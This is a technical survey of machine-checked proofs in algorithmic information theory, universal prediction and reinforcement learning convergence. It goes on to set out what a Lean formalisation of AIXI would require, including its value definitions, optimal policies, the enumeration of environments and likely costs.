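| Catt and Norrish | HOL4 | λ-calculus | Invariance, uncomputability, Kraft inequality and finite converse, inequalities for plain and prefix-free complexity | 5,814 lines |
| Forster and colleagues | Coq | Assumed universal function | Invariance, uncomputability, nonrandom numbers form a simple set | Not given |
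| Milovanov | Lean | Mathlib's partial computable functions | Invariance, uncomputability, and selected results from most areas of a textbook | Not given |
| *IcTheory* | Lean | Universal machine on bit strings | Much of the theory of incremental compression | Not given |

Invariance and uncomputability now have machine-checked proofs in three proof assistants, each with a different treatment of computation, so a flaw in one kernel or definition is unlikely to account for all three. The prefix-free theory, which the universal prior needs, is much less protected against such flaws because only the Lean library takes it as far as algorithmic probability. Trucchi, Kirst and Forster (2025) may provide a second version in Rocq, Coq's successor. In *Exploring randomness computably*, they plan to extend the synthetic approach to prefix-free complexity and random infinite sequences.

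## Which theorems about prediction and learning have been machine-checked?

Researchers have machine-checked convergence theorems for universal predictors and for two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The predictors take no actions and handle sequences in which each symbol may depend on all earlier symbols. The learning algorithms handle actions, but only in environments with finitely many states, where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

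### Solomonoff induction in Lean

Milovanov's Lean library contains the formal version of Solomonoff's convergence theorem. *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* reports that by June 2026 the library had lemmas about mixtures and dominance, which are the first step of the proof. The later overview, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, names the Lean theorems behind many of its entries but not behind Solomonoff induction, and it includes no formal statements, so anyone who wants to cite the theorem needs to read its statement in the code.

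The textbook theorem to compare it with is short. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, gives it in this form: for every computable measure $P$ and each bit $b$,

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big(P(b\mid x)-M(b\mid x)\big)^2=O(K(P)).$$

The sum runs over all finite strings $x$, and the right side means "at most a constant times $K(P)$". Since $P(x)$ is the probability that the sequence begins with $x$, the left side is the expected total squared error, as in the bound derived earlier.

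The theorem assumes that $P$ is a computable measure and $M$ is a universal semimeasure. Milovanov requires every value $P(x)$ to be a rational number that a program outputs exactly. This excludes a coin that lands heads with probability $1/\sqrt2$, although a program can compute that number to any precision. $M$ can be any universal semimeasure, so applying the theorem to Solomonoff's sum over programs also needs a proof that the sum dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

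The bound treats the two bits separately because the probabilities $M$ gives them can sum to less than 1. Hutter corrects this by rescaling both predictions. Milovanov instead gives all the missing probability to the bit other than $b$, which turns $M$ into a measure and leaves its predictions of $b$ unchanged.

The meaning of a formal statement also depends on how Lean does arithmetic, so its infinite sums and subtractions are the first things to check. Mathlib gives a divergent sum of real numbers the value 0, so a theorem that only bounds such a sum could be true of a predictor with infinite total error. Many of the library's results avoid this problem by using a number system that includes infinity. But subtraction in that system returns 0 when the true answer would be negative, so a careless formula for squared error would ignore all errors in one direction.

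The overview also lists "Solomonoff prediction of selected bits". This presumably concerns sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as when every second bit repeats the one before it and the others are arbitrary. An agent faces a similar problem, because its percepts may follow a rule even if its actions do not.

### Predicting with the best single explanation

The overview has more detail about another predictor, which uses one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over all of them. Milovanov (2020), in *Prediction and MDL for Infinite Sequences*, designed it to avoid the failure that Hutter and Muchnik had found, in which a universal mixture does not converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. (MDL stands for *minimum description length*.) After seeing a string $x$, the predictor picks the computable measure $Q$ with the smallest value of

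$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$$

and gives the next bit $b$ the probability $Q(xb)/Q(x)$. One $K(Q)$ and the logarithm together are the length of a two-part description of $x$. The first part is a program for $Q$, and the second is a code for $x$ based on $Q$'s probabilities, which takes about $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits. The remaining $2K(Q)$ is an extra penalty on complex hypotheses.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin with a 5-bit program and "always 1" with an 8-bit program. After $n$ ones, the fair coin scores $15+n$ and "always 1" scores 24. After up to eight ones, the predictor gives another 1 a probability of ½, and after ten it predicts a 1 with certainty. If a 0 then arrives, "always 1" assigns the sequence probability zero and its score becomes infinite, so the predictor returns to the fair coin.

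Milovanov proved three results for any computable source $P$, and the library has Lean proofs of all three:

- The predictions converge to those of $P$ on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for $P$.
- The squared errors have a finite sum along every such sequence.
- The expected sum of squared errors is finite.

The overview calls the first result *merging*. Probability theorists often use that word for agreement about the entire future, but Milovanov's printed theorem concerns only the next bit.

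The convergence proof compares each hypothesis with the universal prior $M$. On a sequence that is random for $P$, the score of $P$ stays within a constant of $-\log_2 M(x)$. Any hypothesis $Q$ scores at least $2K(Q)-\log_2 M(x)$, up to a constant, so only finitely many hypotheses are simple enough ever to have the lowest score. Without the extra penalty, this lower bound would not grow with $K(Q)$ and the argument would fail. If the sequence is not random for one of the remaining hypotheses, the gap between its score and that of $P$ keeps growing, and eventually $P$ always scores lower.

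The remaining hypotheses are those for which the sequence is random, and Vladimir Vovk proved that their predictions converge to those of $P$. To see why, suppose the predictions of $P$ and one such hypothesis $Q$ kept differing, and define a third measure $R$ that averages them at each step. If $P$ gives the actual next bit a probability of 0.8 and $Q$ gives it 0.2, then $R$ gives it 0.5, which is 1.25 times their geometric mean of 0.4. After 100 such steps, $R$'s probability for the string would be about five billion times the geometric mean of the other two. But $R$ is computable, so on a sequence that is random for both $P$ and $Q$, its probability can exceed each of theirs by at most a constant factor, and the differences between their predictions must therefore shrink to zero.

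In exchange, the predictor has a much weaker error bound. For a 100-bit source, Solomonoff's bound on the expected total error is about 69, whereas Milovanov's is on the order of $K(P)\,2^{1.5K(P)}$, or about $10^{47}$. The exponential factor comes from counting the hypotheses that might win at some point, though Milovanov knows of no sequence on which exponentially many do. Hutter and Muchnik's earlier convergent predictor has a bound doubly exponential in the source's complexity.

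Milovanov also gives bounds that are polynomial in the source's complexity for sources from a restricted class. A program must be able to list the class, and the average of any finite group of its members must also belong to it. One example is the class of measures that a fixed proof system can prove to be computable measures. The library proves a corrected version of these bounds because one lemma in the printed proof is false.

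### Predictors that a computer can run

Neither of these predictors is computable. Vanessa Kosoy looks for predictors that run in polynomial time and make few mistakes on deterministic sequences. To find them, Kosoy replaces Kolmogorov complexity with *stringological* measures, which count the parts in restricted kinds of description. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) compares two of these measures.

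The *arithmetic repetition complexity* of a word $x$, written ARC($x$), counts the symbols given outright and the equations needed to describe it, where each equation copies one evenly spaced run of positions to a later one. The alternating word 0101…01, with 1,024 symbols numbered from 0, has ARC at most 3 because two given symbols, $x[0]=0$ and $x[1]=1$, and one equation, $x[t+2]=x[t]$ for all $t$ up to 1,021, describe the whole word.

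The *zipline complexity*, ZLC($x$), is based on *zipping* words, which means taking one symbol from each in turn until the next symbol is missing. For example, zipping abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c. A program for the alternating word can zip 0 with 0 to get 00, zip 00 with itself to get 0000, and keep doubling to reach 512 zeros after nine zips. It does the same for ones and then zips the two results. The size of a program is the total number of inputs to its zips, here 38, so the ZLC is at most 38.

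Kosoy has a polynomial-time predictor that makes at most on the order of ARC($x$) log $n$ mistakes on a word $x$ of length $n$. Nobody knows a comparable predictor for ZLC. If ARC were always at most ZLC times a power of log $n$, the same predictor would work for ZLC too. Kosoy proved that the ratio of ARC to ZLC is at most of the order of $n^{1/3}$ and asked whether this bound is the best possible.

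Mayer proved that the correct exponent is 1/4. Every word satisfies

$$\mathrm{ARC}(x)\le 2n^{1/4}\,\mathrm{ZLC}(x),$$

and at every large enough length some binary word has a ratio of at least $n^{1/4-o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that goes to zero as $n$ grows. For a word of a trillion symbols, Kosoy's bound allows a ratio of about 45,000 and Mayer's allows 2,000. The lower bound means that Kosoy's predictor does not get the desired guarantee for ZLC by this route, though some other predictor might.

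The exponent comes from a trade-off between describing symbols one by one and copying them in runs. A zipline program is short when it uses the same piece in many places, and each use puts the piece's symbols at evenly spaced positions in the word. An equation can copy a long run of these symbols at once, but many short runs may crowd together near the start. Mayer picks a threshold $\mu$, describes the symbols before it one by one, and copies the rest in runs. The size of the description per input of the program is then of the order of $\mu+\sqrt n/\mu$, which is smallest when $\mu$ is about $n^{1/4}$. For the lower bound, Mayer fills the reused pieces with random bits, arranged so that each equation can copy at most about $\log^2 n$ of the relevant new bits.

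Lean has checked every numbered definition, statement and proof step in Mayer's own argument, except some comparisons with grammars and Lempel–Ziv compression that rely on other people's theorems. The checked proofs use only the standard axioms. Of the results Mayer cites, the formalisation covers one of Kosoy's inequalities, a lemma about where the reused pieces land, and two bounds from number theory that Mathlib already had. The verified result relates two ways of describing a word. Its consequence for prediction still depends on Kosoy's own proof of a bound on the predictor's mistakes, which the formalisation does not cover.

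AI agents found the constructions and proofs and wrote the Lean code. Mayer checked the formal versions of the three main results against the text.

### Planning in a known world

The checked theorems about reinforcement learning concern Markov decision processes. An agent that knows how likely each action is to lead to each state can find the best policy by *value iteration*. It starts with any guess at the value of each state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest total it can get from one action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the guesses for the next state. For a single state that gives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, a guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9, so the guesses converge.

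*Policy iteration* calculates the values of the current policy, uses them to switch to better actions where there are any, and repeats. With finitely many states and actions there are only finitely many policies, so the process ends.

Vajjha and colleagues verified value iteration and policy iteration in Coq in 2021, in the CertRL project. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz published Isabelle proofs about methods of this kind in 2022 and 2025. Zhang classes this work as dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning because the algorithms involve no randomness.

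### Learning from samples

An agent that does not know the probabilities can estimate values from experience. *Temporal-difference learning* corrects one estimate after each step. Suppose the current state's estimated value is 5, the reward is 1, the next state's estimated value is 6 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target for the current state is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 5 to 5.14. The linear version calculates each estimate as a weighted sum of the state's features and adjusts the weights. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action, and updates it as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimate.

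Zhang's Lean theorems show that both algorithms converge with probability one. Besides finitely many states and a fixed policy, they require that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other and that its visits to states are not periodic. For Q-learning, these last two conditions apply to state-action pairs. The step size at time $t$ must be $1/(t+2)^\nu$, with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1. The linear theorem also requires linearly independent features, and it uses the policy's average reward in each state instead of the reward for the action taken.

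Vajjha and colleagues, working in Coq, and Chevallier, working in Isabelle, had earlier checked a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky that can be used to prove convergence for an older form of Q-learning. Neither project completed the proof for Q-learning itself. In the older form, the step size depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. The usual modern form does not track these counts, and Zhang points out that applying Dvoretzky's theorem to it requires a further proof that the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity.

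Zhang's proof instead uses a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Let $z_n\ge0$ measure the squared distance between the estimates and the correct answer after $n$ steps. Suppose that

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\mid\text{past}]\ \le\ (1-T_n)\,z_n+C\,T_n^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the positive numbers $T_n$ have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one. Then $z_n$ goes to zero with probability one. The first term on the right pulls the error towards zero, and the second allows for noise. With $T_n=0.01$ and $C=1$, for example, the error shrinks on average whenever it is above 0.01, and this threshold falls with $T_n$.

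The theorem can be proved by adding all the remaining noise, $C(T_n^2+T_{n+1}^2+\dots)$, to $z_n$. The sum never rises on average, and a nonnegative quantity with that property approaches a finite limit with probability one. The remaining noise shrinks to zero, so $z_n$ approaches the same limit. That limit cannot be positive, because the pull $T_nz_n$ would then remove an infinite amount in total.

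To apply the theorem, Zhang needs a distance that the algorithm shrinks on average. The ordinary squared distance works for linear temporal-difference learning. For Q-learning, the standard argument shows only that the largest single error shrinks, so Zhang uses a *p*-norm with large $p$, which closely approximates the largest error but is smooth.

The inequality follows fairly directly if the samples are independent. But each state in a run depends on the one before, so the noise may not average out at each step. Zhang therefore groups the steps into blocks. Over a long enough block, the starting state largely stops affecting the process, and the remaining bias is small enough to count as part of the $T_n^2$ term. A separate argument controls the estimates within each block. The proof requires $\nu$ to exceed 2/3 because of the block method, and Zhang calls this requirement an artefact of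 the proof. With independent samples, any positive step sizes work if their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

The usual textbook proofs approximate the algorithm's path with a differential equation, but Zhang judged that Mathlib had too little material on these equations for this approach. Conditional expectation was the hardest part of the chosen route. It took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project, to prove that the average of a function of a later state is a sum weighted by transition probabilities. This is obvious to a person, but Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, and the proof also had to unpack the construction of infinite runs.

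Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* organises its code to mirror Mathlib so that parts of it can move there. gasstationmanager's *Updates* reports a second Lean version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem as part of a convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks.

### From states to histories

Any environment becomes a Markov decision process if one treats the whole history as the state. Value iteration still works if the agent knows the environment, because discounting and bounded rewards make the errors shrink, however many states there are.

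Zhang's learning theorems no longer apply when each history is treated as a state, because they require finitely many states that the agent keeps revisiting. With two actions and two percepts, there are $4^t$ possible histories after $t$ cycles, and none recurs. The requirement also excludes the traps that universal agents may face. The theorems keep the policy fixed during learning, so they do not address how an agent should explore. Whether AIXI and its variants are asymptotically optimal depends on how they explore.

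Two theorems used in the proofs do not require the Markov property. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem allows the next error to depend on the entire past. Mathlib's version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Zhang uses to combine one-step probabilities into a probability measure over infinite runs, also allows dependence on the entire past.

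## What would a machine-checked theory of AIXI require?

Nobody appears to have published a formalisation of AIXI in any proof assistant. The closest work concerns *bandits*, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean* proves regret bounds for several strategies, including one that tries every machine for a while and then commits to the one that paid best. Its definitions of an agent and an environment are far more general than bandits require, because every action and percept can depend on the whole history.

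A theory of AIXI can start from similar definitions and add, in order, a Bayesian mixture, a value function, an optimal policy and a list of all lower semicomputable environments. Only the list needs computability theory. The earlier parts work for any countable class of environments, so someone could check several optimality theorems without defining programs.

### Histories, policies and environments

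The main lines of the Lean definitions, shortened from the project's page *Defining an Algorithm*, are

```
policy   : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Iic n → α × R) α
feedback : (n : ℕ) → Kernel ((Iic n → α × R) × α) R
```

Here `α` is the type of actions and `R` is the type of feedback, which for AIXI would be a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward. `Iic n → α × R` is the type of histories with one action and one piece of feedback for each cycle from 0 to n. In probability theory, a *kernel* is a rule that gives a measure on one type for each element of another, and is unrelated to the kernel that checks proofs. So `policy` gives a distribution over the next action for each history, and `feedback` gives a distribution over the next percept for each history and action. *LeanBandits.Algorithm* combines the two into a single rule for the next action and percept.

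*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) states the theorem for a sequence of Markov kernels, each giving the distribution of the next result based on the results so far. The theorem yields exactly one distribution over infinite histories that agrees with all the kernels. *LeanBandits*, Degenne and Rauber's plan for the bandit project, applies it to an agent interacting with an environment. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) credits Marion with the Lean proof and describes a nuisance for any work on histories. Lean treats ((a, b), c) and (a, (b, c)) as objects of different types, so a careless formalisation ends up with many conversions between them.

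Many of AIXI's hypotheses are not Markov kernels. A program that may stop has one-step probabilities that add up to less than one, and Mathlib's theorem does not cover it. A simpler definition, which uses only finite histories, avoids the problem:

```
structure Env (A E : Type*) [Fintype E] where
  p     : List (A × E) → ℝ≥0∞
  start : p [] ≤ 1
  step  : ∀ h a, ∑ e, p (h ++ [(a, e)]) ≤ p h
```

`p h` is the probability that the environment produces the percepts in `h` if the agent takes the actions in `h`, and `ℝ≥0∞` is the type of nonnegative real numbers and infinity. The `step` condition requires that, for any next action, the probabilities of the histories after each possible next percept sum to at most the probability of the history so far. If both conditions used `=` instead of `≤`, the environment would lose no probability.

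Storing `p` instead of one-step probabilities also avoids division. The probability of the next percept is the probability of the longer history divided by that of the shorter one. If the shorter history is impossible, Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0, so an environment that never stops would seem to lose all its probability there. The choice also affects computability. A product of lower semicomputable one-step probabilities is lower semicomputable, but some environments have a lower semicomputable `p` without lower semicomputable one-step probabilities, because a ratio of two rising estimates can fall.

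Theorems about what happens with probability one still need a measure on infinite histories. Wyeth and Hutter knew of no published formal theory of semimeasures on infinite sequences beyond some conjectures in a textbook. They prove that a semimeasure with total weight 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure on the set of finite and infinite sequences, where each finite string receives the probability that the semimeasure loses there. They describe the proof as a routine use of Carathéodory's theorem, which extends a measure from simple sets to complicated ones. Marion's proof uses the same kind of extension, so the tools already exist in Lean.

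In Lean, the easiest way to get this measure may be to add a percept called "stop", which receives the missing probability and then repeats forever. Every environment then becomes a Markov kernel. However, the missing probability is generally not lower semicomputable, because it is the difference between two quantities that a program can only approximate from below. A formalisation would therefore keep `p` for questions about computability and use the extended measure for questions about probability.

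### The mixture

The proof that a Bayesian mixture of environments is itself an `Env` exchanges the sum over percepts with the sum over environments. With real numbers, this would require a proof that the sums converge. In `ℝ≥0∞` every sum has a value and the order of summation never matters, and Mathlib has the general lemmas. Dominance is even easier to prove, since a single term of the sum cannot exceed the total. This part of the theory might take a few dozen lines.

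The definition above requires `p [] ≤ 1` rather than `p [] = 1` because the customary weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ add up to less than 1. Hutter's proof from 2000 that the mixture is a valid environment uses only the inequality. Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem, however, assumes that the empty history has weight exactly 1. Resetting only that value to 1 reconciles the two, and treats the unused weight as lost before the first percept.

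### Two definitions of value

The literature contains two formulas for the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$. Write $\nu^\pi(h)$ for the probability of the history $h$ when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, $H_t$ for the set of histories with $t$ cycles, and $\gamma_t$ for the discount weight of cycle $t$. The *recursive* value is

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{h\in H_t}\gamma_t\,r_t(h)\,\nu^\pi(h),$$

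and the *iterative* value is

$$W=\lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sum_{h\in H_m}\nu^\pi(h)\sum_{t=1}^{m}\gamma_t\,r_t(h).$$

The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability that the history reaches it, while the iterative value multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the history reaches cycle $m$. The two are equal if no probability is lost.

The recursive and iterative values differ in a two-cycle example without discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1 in cycle one with certainty, half the probability is then lost, and the reward in cycle two is 0. The recursive value is 1 × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1. The iterative value is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, because it counts the first reward only in histories that reach cycle two. If half the remaining probability were lost after every cycle and all later rewards were 0, the iterative value would fall to 0.25 with three cycles and tend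 to 0 as more were added, while the recursive value would stay at 1.

*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* justifies preferring the recursive formula on the grounds that the agent should get credit for rewards it earned before the percepts stopped. Leike and Hutter prove that a policy that maximises the iterative value need not maximise expected reward. In an example like theirs, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The iterative values are 0 and 0.01, so an agent maximising iterative value takes the second action, even though its reward is a hundredth as large.

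Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI is iterative. It counts only programs that produce every percept up to the last cycle $m$, so a program that stops earlier contributes nothing, even if it has already produced rewards. A faithful formalisation of that line would define a different agent from the one in many later theorems. The notation also makes the iterative and recursive values easy to confuse, because Leike and Hutter write $V$ for the iterative value and $W$ for the recursive one, while Wyeth and Hutter write $V$ for the recursive value.

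The recursive formula is also easier to work with in Lean. It is a sum of nonnegative terms, so exchanging sums again shows that the value in a mixture is the weighted average of the values in its environments. The iterative formula also requires moving a limit past an infinite sum, which takes a separate theorem and a bound on the rewards. Leike and Hutter show that the recursive value of the best policy is limit-computable, but they have no such result for the iterative value.

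Wyeth and Hutter study a third definition, which treats the missing probability as ignorance. Any continuations of a history can receive the probability lost after that history, and the value is the expected reward under the worst assignment. This value is a Choquet integral, and it equals the recursive value if rewards are nonnegative and 0 is a possible reward, since the worst assignment then uses continuations where every later reward is 0.

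The equality can fail when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1, and always choosing the riskier action 2 has a recursive value of ⅔. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the opponent has to give a reward of at least 1 in every later cycle. This raises the value of always choosing 2 to 4/3 and reverses the ranking. If a programmer adds 0 to the type of rewards, the value drops back to ⅔, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0. Adding an unused reward to the type does not change the recursive value.

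### A best policy

Defining AIXI requires a proof that some policy has the highest value in the mixture. For a finite lifetime, this is immediate. With two actions, two percepts and three cycles, a deterministic policy chooses an action at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies, and at least one of them has the highest value.

An infinite lifetime allows infinitely many policies, so Wyeth and Hutter use compactness to show that an optimal one exists. A deterministic policy assigns one of finitely many actions to each history, and Tychonoff's theorem makes the space of these policies compact. Policies that agree for a long time have similar values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount weights of $2^{-t}$, two policies that agree for the first ten cycles differ in value by at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. The value is therefore continuous, and a continuous function on a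 compact space reaches its maximum. Mathlib has both of these general theorems, and the remaining work is to connect them to the definition of value.

The argument fails without discounting. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that rewards the agent only the first time it chooses action 1, with a reward of $1-1/t$ if that happens in cycle $t$. An agent that waits until cycle 10 gets 0.9, and one that waits until cycle 100 gets 0.99. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets 0, so no policy is optimal.

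The formal definition must also specify how AIXI behaves after histories that it would never produce. Suppose AIXI always opens with action 1. Its behaviour after opening with action 2 does not affect its initial value, so a policy could have the highest initial value and still act absurdly after action 2. Some theorems use only the initial value, but others compare policies after arbitrary histories. For those, the definition should require the best action after every history to which the mixture gives positive probability. When several actions tie, Lean's axiom of choice can pick one, and a good theorem will hold whichever it picks.

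### Listing the environments

So far, the class of environments has been arbitrary. AIXI requires the class to contain every lower semicomputable environment and the mixture to be lower semicomputable too. One way to build such a class is to enumerate all programs and treat each one's output on a history $h$ and a stage $k$ as its estimate of `p h` at that stage. No algorithm can pick out the programs that describe an environment, so the construction must repair those that don't without altering those that do.

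Some programs never return an answer. Running a program for only $k$ steps at stage $k$, and keeping the highest estimate so far, ensures that the calculation always ends and the estimate never falls. Mathlib's theory of computable functions includes an interpreter with a step limit. Hutter's proof achieves the same thing by approximating from below with primitive recursive functions, which always halt.

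Other programs give the continuations of a history more total probability than the history itself. Ignoring every stage at which this happens would rule out some valid environments. Suppose that at stage $k$ the estimate for a history is $1-1/k$ and the estimates for its two possible continuations are ½ each. In the limit the history has probability 1 and the condition holds. But at every finite stage the continuations add up to more than the history, so every stage would be ignored.

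A better repair raises the estimate for the shorter history. At stage $k$ the calculation starts with histories of $k$ cycles and works backwards. For each shorter history, it adds up the estimates for the next percepts under each action, and replaces the history's estimate with the largest total if that is higher. In the example, the shorter history's estimate rises from $1-1/k$ to 1. If the program describes an environment, the raised estimates never exceed the true probabilities, so they approach the right limit. If the estimate for the empty history would rise above 1, the program does not describe an environment, and the calculation keeps the previous stage's estimates forever.

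A formal proof would then show that every item on the list is an environment and that every lower semicomputable environment is on it. If the $i$th item has weight $2^{-i}$, proving that the mixture is lower semicomputable requires no theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ affect the size of the bounds, and a formalisation could take these weights from the existing complexity libraries. Milovanov's Lean library also has semimeasures on strings, but AIXI needs a version whose probabilities depend on actions.

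### Checking Pareto optimality

The theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is a good test of the definitions because its proof is short, even though the property is trivial in the full class. For a finite class, a Lean-style version reads:

```
theorem pareto {ι Policy : Type*} [Fintype ι]
    (w : ι → ℝ) (V : Policy → ι → ℝ) (best : Policy)
    (hw : ∀ i, 0 < w i)
    (hbest : ∀ q, ∑ i, w i * V q i ≤ ∑ i, w i * V best i) :
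    ¬ ∃ q, (∀ i, V best i ≤ V q i) ∧ (∃ j, V best j < V q j) := by
  rintro ⟨q, hall, j, hj⟩
  have h1 : ∀ i, w i * V best i ≤ w i * V q i :=
    fun i => mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (hall i) (hw i).le
  have h2 : w j * V best j < w j * V q j :=
    mul_lt_mul_of_pos_left hj (hw j)
  have h3 : ∑ i, w i * V best i < ∑ i, w i * V q i :=
    Finset.sum_lt_sum (fun i _ => h1 i) ⟨j, Finset.mem_univ j, h2⟩
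  exact not_le.mpr h3 (hbest q)
```

The type `ι` indexes the environments, `w i` is the weight of environment i, and `V q i` is the value of policy q in that environment. The hypothesis `hw` is that every weight is positive, and `hbest` is that `best` has the highest weighted average value. The statement after the colon is that no policy q does at least as well as `best` in every environment and better in at least one.

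The proof assumes that such a q exists and derives a contradiction:

- The `rintro` line names the rival q, the fact `hall` that it is never worse, and an environment j in which, by `hj`, it is better.
- `h1` multiplies each inequality in `hall` by a weight, which preserves it because no weight is negative.
- `h2` multiplies the strict inequality for j by `w j`, which keeps it strict because `w j` is positive.
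- `h3` adds up all the environments. No term is larger for `best` and one is smaller, so its total is smaller.
- The last line points out that `h3` contradicts `hbest`.

The table shows three policies in two environments, first with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and then with the second weight set to zero.

| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Average, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Average, weights 0.7 and 0 |
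|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, policy A has the highest average. B does better than A in environment 2 but worse in environment 1, and C never does better than A, so A is Pareto optimal. If the second weight is zero, C ties with A for the highest average but is not Pareto optimal, because A equals C in environment 1 and beats it in environment 2. The formal proof would fail at `h2`, which would need a proof that 0 < 0.

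In the theorem, `V` is an arbitrary table of numbers, and nothing refers to histories, programs or rewards. To apply the theorem to an agent that maximises value in the mixture, one must also show that this value is the weighted average in `hbest`. For the recursive definition, this follows from the exchange of sums described above.

Mathlib assigns the value 0 to divergent sums of real numbers, which matters here too because AIXI's class is infinite. Suppose every weight were 1, `best` had value 0.5 in every environment and a rival had value 1 in every environment. Both sums would diverge and be set to 0, so `hbest` would hold even though `best` does worse than the rival in every environment. The infinite version therefore needs a hypothesis that the weights have a finite sum. Together with values between 0 and 1, this makes all the sums converge.

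### Which theorems would be harder?

Nobody has tried to formalise the other main theorems, so this ranking from easiest to hardest is an estimate, based on what each proof needs beyond the definitions.

| Theorem | Additional material |
|---|---|
| AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score | Value in the mixture as a weighted average |
| Every policy is Pareto optimal in the full class | A program that reproduces one finite history and then checks one action |
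| A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a chosen policy | A program that combines the mixture with the policy, and a calculation of posterior weights |
| AIXI learns the value of its own policy | Conditional probabilities on infinite histories, and convergence of predictions |
| Self-optimising theorem | The same convergence, and a comparison with a second policy |
| Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean | Random draws from the posterior, and effective horizons |
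| Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal | Information gain, and entropy over infinitely many environments |
| AIXI is not limit-computable | A formal theory of limit-computable real functions, and a diagonal argument |
| Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium | Reflective oracles, infinitely repeated games, and convergence for several agents at once |

The difficulty increases most at the theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy, because this theorem is about what happens with probability one on infinite histories, while the results above it concern finite histories and sums. Such theorems need conditional expectations, which were the hardest part of Zhang's project, but others could now adapt its library's results on the same kind of probability space.

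The general proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It implies that if a mixture dominates the truth, its predictions about the entire infinite future become correct. A fixed discount factor allows a shorter proof. With a factor of 0.9, everything after the next 44 cycles carries less than 1 per cent of the remaining weight. The mixture's estimate of the policy's value can then be wrong by at most 0.01 plus the error in predicting those 44 cycles. The argument that bounds Solomonoff's total error also bounds the total error over blocks of 44 cycles, at 44 times the original figure, so the error in predicting the next 44 cycles goes to zero with probability one. A formal proof of the prediction theorem could therefore be extended to this result without formalising the Blackwell-Dubins theorem.

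### What would it cost?

*Clawristotle* (2026) reports the cost of two Lean projects in which AI agents wrote the code under human direction.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Days | Cost of AI models | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady states of a system of equations for plasma | 10,445 | 10 | about $6,300 | $0.60 |
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem in geometry | 5,061 | 35 | about $15,000 | $2.96 |

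The geometry project was half as long but cost more than twice as much, so the number of lines is a poor guide to cost, though the range still allows a rough estimate. If the definitions, the list of environments and the three easiest theorems in the ranking took 5,000 lines, slightly less than the HOL4 work on Kolmogorov complexity, they would cost between $3,000 and $15,000 at these rates. A 15,000-line library that also included the convergence theorems would cost between $9,000 and $44,000. Both projects date from spring 2026, and newer models may well be cheaper for the same work.

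These prices don't include people's time. In both projects a human chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, and both theorems had a settled form in a published source. AIXI would need more of this work, because someone would have to choose between definitions of value, decide how the agent acts after histories it would never produce, and check that the chosen class is the one meant in the informal theorem.

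AI systems can help review such choices, but it is unclear how well. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), a paper that AI wrote except for one page, describes an archive of 211 Lean projects with about 3.2 million lines. The archive's AI reviewers look for mismatches between formal statements and the results they are supposed to express. The median price per report was $0.20 for 285 early reports and the equivalent of $89 for six later ones. Nobody independently measured how often the reviewers were right.

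A finished library also needs upkeep, since new versions of Lean and Mathlib break old proofs. One upgrade caused compiler errors in 100 of the 143 projects then in Ilin's archive, while another affected only 3 of 148. AI agents made most of the initial repairs, though some upgrades needed further work. A formalisation of AIXI would be easier to maintain in a shared collection such as Ilin's archive or Lean Machine Learning, which aims to provide a common framework for learning algorithms.

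## What has been machine-checked about agents that reason about programs?

Agents that read each other's source code have a machine-checked theory, though AIXI still does not. These agents are ordinary programs that predict an opponent by searching for proofs about its code, so they need no reflective oracle. In 2026 researchers formalised many results about them in Lean, settling a problem open since 2022 and correcting a published answer.

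### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

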